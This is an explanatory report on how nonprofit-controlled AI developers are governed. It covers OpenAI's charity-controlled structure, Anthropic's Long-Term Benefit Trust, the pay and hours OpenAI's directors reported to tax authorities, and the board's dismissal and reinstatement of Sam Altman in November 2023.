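# Volunteer and Unpaid Boards of Nonprofit-Controlled AI Developers

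## What does it mean for a nonprofit to control an AI company?

A charity controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The charity, called OpenAI, Inc. until it became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, chooses the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and those directors hire and supervise the managers. For most of the charity's history, its outside directors (board members who were not employees or executives) were largely part-time volunteers, and most were unpaid through 2023. The business's revenue reached US$10 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

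OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help scale up its research and products, and gave that subsidiary its present legal form in October 2025. The nonprofit and the subsidiary share the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

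### Charities have no owners

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. This rule is called the non-distribution constraint. A nonprofit hospital, for example, can make money every year and spend it on a new wing. A nonprofit can also pay salaries to employees and fees to directors, provided the amounts are reasonable for their work. But it can't give anyone a share of the profits, as a company does when it pays dividends to stockholders.

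Charities are the nonprofits that serve the public. The Maine Attorney General's Office contrasts them with organizations that benefit their own members, such as labor unions and homeowners' associations, which it does not oversee. (An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who enforces charity law on the public's behalf.) According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Is Our Organization a Charity?*, an organization counts as a charity in that state if it is exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code or if the state classifies it as a "nonprofit public benefit corporation". Despite the similar name, the "public benefit corporation" that OpenAI Group became in 2025 is a for-profit company.

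In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the leading explanation of why anyone would want a business under this constraint, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, starts from it. Customers who can't judge what they are buying, such as patients in an emergency, have reason to prefer a seller with no stockholders to enrich. The argument seems to carry over to AI, since few people outside a developer can check how carefully it tested a model. But the constraint binds only the charity. OpenAI Group has ordinary stockholders, who gain when the company does, so its customers get less of the assurance Hansmann described than a nonprofit hospital's patients do.

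The absence of owners also makes a charity's board harder to hold accountable. A charity has no stockholders to elect directors, put forward proposals or inspect the books. Its sitting directors usually choose their own successors, so nobody outside the board can vote them out. The law professor Linda Sugin notes that attorneys general and fellow directors can sue over a breach of duty, but donors and beneficiaries generally cannot.

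*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* offers a more hopeful view of this gap, arguing that a shared purpose can stand in for stockholders' monitoring by aligning employees' incentives and restraining managers who might otherwise serve themselves. That would explain why charities have successfully controlled brewers and furniture makers. The essay's evidence is tentative, though. It relies partly on anecdote, and it counts better products, better workplaces and longer survival as success while conceding that these are difficult to quantify. A company could also do well on all three measures even if its board had never overruled a manager.

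### What directors owe

A charity has no owners, so the law relies on its directors' duties instead. Directors are fiduciaries, meaning they must use their power for someone else's good, and state regulators usually describe their obligations as duties of care, loyalty and obedience.

The duty of care requires directors to act in good faith and as attentively as an ordinarily prudent person would in the same position. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in *Fiduciary Duties of Directors of Charitable Organizations* that directors should read the papers before a meeting, ask questions, review the executives' performance and pay, exercise independent judgment and investigate warnings of mismanagement. They need not run the organization from day to day. The California Attorney General's Office (2024) also lets directors delegate daily operations to competent staff, so long as they keep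 ultimate authority. At an AI developer, a director voting on whether to release a model would read the safety test results beforehand and ask what the testers did not have time to try.

Loyalty means putting the organization's interests ahead of one's own. Suppose the developer is about to sign a large contract for computer chips, and one director owns shares in the supplier. That director should disclose the shares and stay out of the vote.

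The duty of obedience requires directors to follow the law, the organization's governing documents and its mission. A director of the OpenAI Foundation would have to oppose a deal that worked against the foundation's mission of benefiting all of humanity, even if the deal was legal and lucrative.

Scholars dispute whether obedience is a separate duty. Sugin has argued that it is, while the Maine office names only care and loyalty as primary duties, though it also tells board members that their job is to see that the charity fulfils its purpose. The disagreement matters more for a charity with a big business than for a soup kitchen, because a diligent and honest board could make the company steadily more valuable while its conduct moved away from the charity's purpose. People who study nonprofits call this mission drift, and obedience is the duty that most plainly forbids it.

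### Control without most of the shares

An ordinary share of stock carries both a claim on the company's money and a vote on who sits on its board, but a company can separate the two. When the new structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. If votes simply matched equity, the other stockholders together could outvote the Foundation. Its control comes from special voting rights that no other stockholder has. According to OpenAI, these rights let the Foundation appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board and replace directors at any time.

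According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates that followed the restructuring, the Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint directors but not the exclusive right to remove them. Someone else could therefore dismiss a director the Foundation wanted to keep, although only the Foundation could name the replacement.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the developer of the Claude models, separates voting power from financial ownership even more sharply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes a majority of the company's directors through a special class of stock that carries no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public. A different special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, according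 to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors can therefore own a large part of Anthropic without controlling either the board majority or general stockholder votes.

This kind of control is indirect. NDTV Profit points out that the LTBT has no direct power to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, or remove the ones who refused. Control is more direct at OpenAI because the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group overlap. Under the October 2025 plan, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter would also sit on OpenAI Group's board, which Kolter would attend as a non-voting observer. The overlap lets the Foundation act faster, but it also means that its directors are mostly assessing themselves when they assess OpenAI Group's board.

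Equity still matters because it affects the charity's incentives. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, and the Foundation also holds a warrant that will bring it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says this aligns incentives, and the stake does give the Foundation a lot of money for its own work. It also gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid anything that slows the company down, including its own interventions. A trust whose stock carries no economic rights avoids that problem but gets no money from the stock.

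### Public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions instead require directors of a PBC to balance those financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit stated in the company's charter.

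In July 2026, a Delaware court considered how much freedom this gives directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had agreed to convert debt into shares, which would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85% and heavily dilute the other stockholders. Stockholders sued, claiming the committee behind the deal should have pursued alternatives that paid them more. The court ruled against them. Directors who sell control of a conventional corporation must seek the best value for stockholders, but the court declined to extend that obligation to a PBC, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported on the day of the decision.

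Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may put the mission ahead of stockholders' returns, but very little forces them to. The law treats a decision about how to balance the two as proper if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the company is meant to benefit, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. In an unlisted company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. For OpenAI Group in October 2025, that meant a holding worth about $10 billion, based on the value OpenAI put on the Foundation's stake. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares can be enough. OpenAI also accepted special terms on safety decisions in 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Otherwise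 the directors decide the balance, so the power to choose them matters more than the company's status as a PBC.

Anthropic gave that power to a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead. Delaware's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, makes such a trust valid even if its aim is not charitable and it has no identifiable beneficiary. Since no beneficiary can sue, the trust's terms or a court can appoint an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to the purpose. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained that Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough.

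*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* groups OpenAI and Anthropic together as businesses controlled by a nonprofit or something like it, but they differ in ways that affect whether a board can oversee managers. OpenAI has a controlling nonprofit in the full sense, a charity with the legal power to choose the directors of a business. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the company's board, and the trustees have no business of their own to run and no stake to protect. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, builds AI models itself, so its board supervises its own staff directly, with no separate company or outside stockholders in between.

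### Monitoring in three steps

A board with the right to appoint directors must also know when to use it. That requires monitoring, which means getting information about managers' conduct, judging it, and acting on that judgment. A board can do one of these tasks well and fail at the next, and each makes different demands on board members who have other jobs.

Obtaining information is awkward for directors because most of it comes from the managers they are reviewing. In Minnesota, for instance, a charity must let directors inspect its accounts, minutes and voting agreements when they have a proper purpose. This right is less useful to a director who doesn't know what to ask for, and at an AI developer the important facts may be in a test log or in an engineer's private doubts about a launch date. A part-time director needs time to read and a way to reach staff without going through the chief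 executive. The terms of access also matter. Anthropic's trustees can request information from the company, but Morley and colleagues note that it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data.

Judging takes expertise, and a New York case suggests that a well-meaning board can fail badly without it. Between 1998 and 2006, St. Clare's Hospital in Schenectady paid about $3.2 million of the roughly $15.2 million in recommended contributions to a pension plan for some of its employees. The plan later failed, and more than 1,100 people lost some or all of their pensions. *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop* (Sugarman, 2026), a presentation from the state attorney general's office, reproduces testimony from the trial. The board's chairman, a Catholic bishop, was sure that he had received the hospital's accounts, but he had not noticed the missing contributions and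 nobody had pointed them out. Another board member, a priest, said that he had no training in finance and had never asked what his duties would be.

The results of a safety test on an AI model are harder to interpret than pension contributions listed in a table. A model may pass because it is safe or because the test was too easy, and a director who works in another field often cannot tell which. That director needs either technical knowledge or advisers who answer to the board. Directors may legitimately rely on a committee of better-qualified colleagues, but the Minnesota Attorney General's Office warns that the full board remains responsible for scrutinizing the committee's work.

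A board needs speed as well as the power to act. When New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association over its leaders' spending, which included private flights to the Bahamas, the judge criticized the board as well as the executives. The judge said the directors had failed to "react quickly and decisively" once questions about the finances arose. One worried director can't make a board respond alone, because it acts by majority vote.

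Sugarman cautions prospective directors that people sometimes join boards without enough time for the work, and the Minnesota office advises anyone in that position to decline. Neither sets a lower standard for unpaid directors. In an ordinary year, a charity's directors may only need to attend a few meetings and do the reading for them. A director of an AI developer could have to put everything else aside for days during a crisis, persuade a majority of the board, and have some idea of who would run the company the next morning.

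## Were OpenAI's directors really unpaid?

Most of OpenAI's outside directors were unpaid through 2023, but two, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, received money from OpenAI entities between 2020 and 2022. In 2024 all eight outside directors received money, most of them more than $125,000, and all of it came from OpenAI's businesses.

The evidence is in Form 990, the public annual return that most US charities must file with the Internal Revenue Service. The form lists a charity's directors, their average weekly hours and their pay. The news organization ProPublica collects these returns, and its *Openai Inc* page gives the pay figures for every year from 2016 to 2024.

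### Pay from the charity and pay from its companies

The form has one column for pay from the charity and another for pay from "related organizations", which for OpenAI has mainly meant the companies the charity controls. Anyone who reads only the first column can mistake an employee for a volunteer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research and sat on its board, received $175,000 from the charity in 2018. In 2020 the charity paid him nothing, but related organizations paid him $298,372.

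By then OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had taken over most of the work and the payroll. The charity's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

The table below covers only outside directors, so it leaves out Sutskever and the other executives who sat on the board. It includes Sam Altman, now the chief executive, for 2016 and 2017, when OpenAI listed him only as a director. From 2018, OpenAI also listed him as president.

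| Year | Outside directors with no reported pay | Paid by the charity | Paid by related organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk | None | None |
| 2017 | Altman, Holden Karnofsky, Musk | None | None |
| 2018 | Adam D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Musk (resigned in February), Sue Yoon | None | None |
| 2019 | D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Yoon | None | None |
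| 2020 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley | Shivon Zilis, $200,000 | None |
| 2021 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Helen Toner | None | Zilis, $100,000; Will Hurd, $67,433 |
| 2022 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, McCauley, Toner | None | Zilis, $75,000; Hurd, $75,000 |
| 2023 | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Lawrence Summers, Bret Taylor, Toner, Zilis | None | None |
| 2024 | None | None | All eight, $971,226 in total |

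Counting each director once per year, the list has 41 entries from 2016 to 2023, and 36 of them show zero pay. Karnofsky, Hoffman, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner received nothing in any year through 2023, a period that covered six years each for D'Angelo and McCauley. They had careers elsewhere. Hoffman, for example, co-founded LinkedIn, and D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

A director with zeros in both columns could still have had a financial interest in OpenAI's decisions, because the columns leave out a director's own investments, including any in companies that buy from OpenAI or compete with it. ProPublica also flags the 2016 and 2017 returns for reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, though its summary doesn't describe them.

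### What were Zilis and Hurd paid for?

Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, received $375,000 over three years. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, received $142,433 over two years. These payments may have been board fees, but the evidence is inconclusive.

Zilis's $200,000 in 2020 is the only payment to an outside director that came from the charity itself. It made up four-fifths of the charity's "executive compensation" that year in ProPublica's summary. The corresponding line on Form 990 covers directors as well as officers and key employees, so the label doesn't show that she had a management job. The written explanations that OpenAI attached to what appears to be its 2021 return describe how a committee of disinterested directors set executives' pay, but they don't mention the payments to Zilis or Hurd.

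Zilis and Hurd may well have been on the same terms. Both received exactly $75,000 in 2022. In 2021, the first year in which Hurd appears, he received about two-thirds as much as Zilis, which is what her rate would have given him if he had joined about four months into the year.

But a board fee would normally go to the whole board, and five other outside directors received nothing in 2021. Perhaps they declined the money, or Zilis and Hurd did consulting or other work that the others didn't. A fee that fell from $200,000 to $75,000 in two years would also be unusual, which makes it more likely that at least the 2020 payment covered more than attending board meetings.

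If the money was for consulting, Zilis and Hurd would still count as unpaid directors in the strict sense that they received nothing for board service. But the distinction would make little difference to their independence. A director who earns $75,000 a year from work that managers assign has a reason to stay on good terms with those managers, perhaps a stronger one than a director who is paid automatically for serving on the board.

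### The change in 2024

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that every outside director was paid. Summers, a former US treasury secretary, received the most, at $143,702. Taylor, who chairs the board, D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000. Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo received $127,500 each, Paul Nakasone $99,030 and Zico Kolter $53,494. Together, they received nearly twice what all outside directors had received over the previous eight years.

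These payments look much more like board fees than the earlier ones do. Every outside director received one, and several of the sums are round and identical. Length of service can't be the only factor, since Desmond-Hellmann, who isn't on the 2023 return, received as much as Taylor and D'Angelo, who are. Extra fees for committee work might explain this, but OpenAI gave no breakdown.

D'Angelo is the only outside director listed on both the 2022 and 2024 returns, and his pay for the same seat rose from nothing to $140,000 a year. Most of the board was replaced after it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then lost a struggle over his reinstatement. OpenAI didn't explain in the return why the new board received fees when most of the old one had not.

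The charity paid none of this money. It took in $691,271 in 2024, less than the directors' combined pay. All twelve related organizations that OpenAI listed were businesses in "research and technology", so the directors' fees came from the companies they were supposed to oversee.

Ordinary corporate directors are also paid by the company they oversee, which is considered normal. The arrangement is more awkward for a charity's directors, who may have to decide that the company should give up revenue for the mission. But the directors controlled the companies that paid them, so a chief executive could not simply have cut off a critical director's fee if the board objected. Who set the fees matters a lot, but OpenAI left that out of the return. The charity had no outside members who could have challenged the fees.

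OpenAI also reported that three people on its list of directors, officers and former officeholders held "profits interests", or claims on a company's future profits, but it didn't name them. Under the tax rules it cited, such an interest has a liquidation value of zero when the company grants it, so the pay columns can be a poor guide to what someone stands to gain. For the eight outside directors, the column for other compensation contains only zeros.

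The public learned about the fees only after OpenAI had completed its restructuring. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, and its release that month drew attention mainly for a change in the charity's mission wording, the subject of Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. While the board was negotiating the restructuring, the latest public return covered 2023 and listed zero pay for every outside director. The attorneys general who reviewed the deal could have asked OpenAI for newer figures.

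### Five hours a week

OpenAI reported that each of the eight outside directors worked an average of five hours a week in 2024, or 260 hours over the year. A director who received $140,000 therefore earned about $540 an hour.

The hourly pay estimate is most reliable for D'Angelo and Taylor, who were already on the 2023 return and so probably served all year. The later return doesn't give start dates for the newer directors. If Desmond-Hellmann started in the spring, for example, she worked fewer than 260 hours at the reported pace and earned more than $540 an hour.

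Together, the eight directors' hours come to 40 a week, or about one full-time job, but that total overstates how much the board can do because much of the time overlaps. A two-hour meeting of all eight uses 16 of those hours, and if each director spends three hours reading the same safety results, the other 24 are gone before anyone has spoken to an engineer or looked into anything management left out of the papers. One full-time person could spend most of the week on those inquiries, but would lack the board's range of experience and have no colleagues to correct a bad judgment.

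The form also asks for hours at related organizations. OpenAI entered zero for all eight outside directors, even though the charity paid them nothing and the related companies paid them $971,226. OpenAI probably counted oversight of the whole group as work for the charity, whose board then governed the businesses too. It did divide other people's time, listing five hours at the charity and 35 at related organizations for Altman. The zeros therefore suggest that an outside director's five hours were meant to cover all their work for OpenAI.

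The five-hour figure looks like a standard estimate, since OpenAI entered it for eight directors. Charities report an average on Form 990 and don't have to attach timesheets. OpenAI gave the same number for Taylor, who chaired the board, and Kolter, who chaired its new Safety and Security Committee, as for directors with no such role mentioned in the return. In 2024 that committee spent 90 days drawing up recommendations on OpenAI's safety and security practices, which must have taken some directors more time than others.

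The directors had a chance to correct the reported hours. According to OpenAI, an audit committee of only independent directors approved the tax return, and the full board received it before filing. But a director reviewing a tax return has little reason to correct five hours to eight.

The estimate could be well off without changing the basic picture. If the directors worked ten hours a week, D'Angelo and Taylor earned about $270 an hour, and the outside directors together worked as many hours as two full-time employees. At 20 hours a week, the rate drops to about $135 and the total rises to four full-time jobs. Even then, each director would have spent only half of a normal working week on OpenAI.

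An average also doesn't show how the hours were spread across the year. A director could spend two hours in most weeks and 50 in a crisis and still average about five. Nor does it show what the directors did with their time. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that the tax forms are poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does and how far that serves its charitable mission. The same limit applies to board work, because Form 990 doesn't distinguish an hour spent questioning a safety team from an hour spent listening to a sales presentation.

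### The missing figures for 2025

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported on the Foundation's 2025 return. *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation* (Dobler, 2026), a German article that cites the newspaper, reports that the Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025. The return itself was not available, so this report has no figures for directors' pay or hours in 2025, and the latest pay figures are for 2024.

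The 2025 hours would be especially useful because the restructuring that October put most of the Foundation's directors on OpenAI Group's board too. If OpenAI entered separate hours for the company, instead of entering zeros again, the form would give a first indication of how directors divide their time between the two boards.

A stock market listing could eventually provide better information about directors' pay, which companies normally disclose in the public version of their registration statement. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft statement to the US securities regulator, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It had not decided when to list its shares.

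## What could OpenAI's board see and do before November 2023?

At the start of 2023, the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI had nine members. By November it had six, only three of them outside directors. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November and took him back the following Tuesday. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they had much more trouble finding out what was happening inside the company, checking what they heard, and holding the company together after the dismissal.

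### From nine directors to six

Three of the nine directors were OpenAI executives: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other six were outside directors: Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Shivon Zilis of Neuralink, former congressman Will Hurd, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Fortune (2023) noted that D'Angelo had his own AI product, Poe. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, had joined in 2018, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Toner, who joined in late 2021, worked on catastrophic AI risks at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Local News Matters (2026) reported.

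Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023, and nobody replaced them before Altman's dismissal. The only new directors on ProPublica's list for that year are Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined when Altman returned. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled a run of quick departures "for different reasons" but could not remember the reasons.

Departures that shrank the board from nine members to six weakened it by leaving fewer people to do its work, but they also made it possible for the board to act against Altman, its chief executive. Dismissing him would have taken five votes on a board of nine but took only four on a board of six. The three outside directors needed one more vote, and Sutskever supplied it. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible while most directors were obviously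 friendly with Altman.

The directors seem to have had little staff of their own. ProPublica's summary of the charity's 2023 return shows no spending on ordinary salaries and wages. The charity paid Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, $50,000, and related organizations paid him $325,000. Even the officer who would normally support the board therefore got most of his pay from the business.

The board had some committees, since a group of disinterested directors had set executives' pay in earlier years and OpenAI announced "additional" committees in March 2024. It also had advisers around the time of the dismissal, because the law firm WilmerHale interviewed them when it reviewed what happened. OpenAI didn't say who the advisers were or whether they included a lawyer who worked only for the board.

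OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees' complaints in the same month. Before that, an engineer worried about a product launch probably had to approach a director in person and trust them to keep the conversation confidential.

### What reached the directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner says the directors learned about it on Twitter. She said so in a podcast interview (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024) and again in video testimony in Musk v. Altman, where she also said she "was used to" the board not being informed (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). In that lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission, and the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

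Zilis similarly testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her evidence warrants caution because she has close ties to Musk, who brought the suit, but Toner had given the same account two years before the trial.

Altman's defenders mostly dispute how much the ChatGPT launch mattered. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts Toner's claim but argues that it would show misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board. ChatGPT's underlying model had been available to software developers since March 2022, and nobody expected the chatbot to become so popular. OpenAI staff internally called it a "low-key research preview", according to *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a forum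 post on the interview. A commenter on that post added that the omission would look worse if the board had spent its meetings on trivial matters, or if a director had asked about new products and been told nothing.

This is a reasonable defense of Altman, but it does little to excuse the board. If the directors never specified which releases they wanted to hear about, they left that decision to the managers they were supposed to oversee. A written rule requiring notice before any public launch would have taken almost no effort to adopt, and Altman's silence would have clearly breached it.

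Toner also said that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Entrepreneur described it as a $175 million fund for young AI companies and quoted its website, which stated that OpenAI itself was not an investor. Altman replied under oath in general terms, saying there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

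The legal owner of a fund doesn't necessarily share in its profits, so Toner's claim doesn't show that Altman stood to make money. The directors still needed to know about the ownership to decide whether it mattered.

Altman did disclose at least one other interest. OpenAI considered a large energy supply agreement with Helion, a fusion company in which he and Brockman had financial interests. Zilis testified that both men's interests were disclosed to the board and that neither voted on the deal. She was still uneasy about the deal because Helion had not yet shown it could produce fusion energy at scale.

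Toner's most serious complaint concerned safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to Local News Matters, she testified that Altman did not give directors "candid and complete information" about safety risks. She said Microsoft had released a version of an OpenAI model without the safety board's approval. She also said the newer GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without a review, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one.

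Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, supported part of this. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to criticize him. But she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023, so she wasn't simply defending the dismissal.

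*There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman largely responded to accusations of dishonesty in court by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he wasn't aware of it. In 2024, Taylor and Summers called him "highly forthcoming" in a reply to Toner and McCauley (*OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors*, Business Insider, 2024). But they were describing his dealings with the new board, and he could have been more open with them after nearly losing his job than he had been with their predecessors.

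McCauley's testimony agreed with Toner's on the main point. She said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that he resisted oversight. The board therefore probably lacked information it needed. It is less certain that Altman intended this, because each of the innocent explanations might have been true, even though Toner found them unconvincing in combination.

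That pattern also helps explain why the directors waited so long. Toner said Altman could always give a harmless-sounding reason for any single incident. A director who hears about one problem every few months, each with an explanation, will struggle to show a pattern unless someone keeps a record.

### Checking the case against Altman

In the autumn of 2023, after Sutskever had discussed Altman with the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against each other. He sent it to the outside directors in a form that would disappear after they read it, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

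The memo gave the outside directors a much better view of the company than they had before, but it relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her. His account of why Altman had left an earlier job running the startup investor Y Combinator also came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever never asked that executive about it.

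Sutskever hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, an executive whose opinion about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo was central to one of the accusations. He said in his deposition that he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to the people he named, he replied that it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in his memo that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they did.

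The accusations could still be true. Murati later confirmed under oath that she believed Altman had misled her about a safety review. But a board about to dismiss a chief executive should expect him to contest the charges, and Sutskever himself came to see secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

More technical expertise probably would not have helped the board much. Sutskever was one of the company's leading researchers, Toner studied AI risks for a living, and D'Angelo ran a technology company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined afterwards lacked similar safety experience. The immediate question was whether Altman had been honest with people, and answering it meant interviewing them and comparing their accounts with the documents.

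Conflicts of interest were a more serious problem. Altman held stakes in several companies that did business with OpenAI, including the payments company Stripe and the chip company Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). D'Angelo had his own AI product, Poe, so decisions about OpenAI's products could affect his business. By the time of the trial, Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported.

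Zilis, who was on the board until 2023, had children with Musk. She told Altman and Brockman this in July 2022, after a media outlet told her it was about to publish the story. The board considered the matter and let her stay. She testified that she didn't discuss her board work with Musk. But for a time the other directors had trusted her independence without knowing about the children, a key fact in judging it.

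In October 2023, shortly before Altman's dismissal, Toner co-wrote a paper that drew attention to criticism of OpenAI and presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably. Altman objected to the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. According to Toner, he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever testified that he found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and that he had at one point supported removing her.

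The four directors who voted to remove Altman weren't impartial, and one of them had recently considered removing another. But their conflicts didn't all favor dismissal. Sutskever had a lot of money at stake in the company's stability but still voted to remove Altman.

### Five days in November

The directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). They told him on a video call on Friday 17 November and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed him and Brockman from the board, and Brockman resigned as president.

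The directors had misjudged how OpenAI's employees would respond. Sutskever said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". McCauley testified that the board soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup".

Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and said this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A charity's directors owe obedience to its purpose, so her answer is less extreme than it would be from an ordinary company director. Closing an AI developer might serve humanity in some circumstances. Sutskever agreed that such a case was conceivable, but he was sure that OpenAI in November 2023 wasn't one.

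The board removed Altman before it had settled on who could replace him. Over the weekend, directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Murati served briefly as interim chief executive. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, also held the top job, and the charity paid him $3,720, according to ProPublica.

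Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Hundreds of employees said they would go. Many of them owned equity in OpenAI, which was valued at more than $80 billion, so they may have supported Altman out of loyalty, financial interest, or both. TIME reported that venture capitalists joined Microsoft and the staff in pressing for his return.

Microsoft's offer was a powerful threat because Microsoft had already invested $13 billion in OpenAI across three deals, held an exclusive license to use and sell OpenAI's technology (though OpenAI could sell it too), and had the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, they could probably have continued much of their work, and the charity would have been left controlling a company with few staff.

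The board had helped create this position. Earlier in 2023 it had approved the largest of the three deals, worth $10 billion, and Zilis testified that she voted for it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume their version of the facts, so his conclusion should be discounted somewhat. But even if he was wrong about the value, a contract that gives an investor the technology also makes it easier for that investor to hire away the staff.

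On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever voted for his return because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he later called the decision "a Hail Mary". He, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with Taylor and Summers.

The outgoing directors prevailed on some points. Altman returned as chief executive but didn't regain his board seat until March 2024, and the new directors commissioned an outside investigation. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. At the time, however, Fortune described the new board as more favorable to Altman.

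### What WilmerHale found

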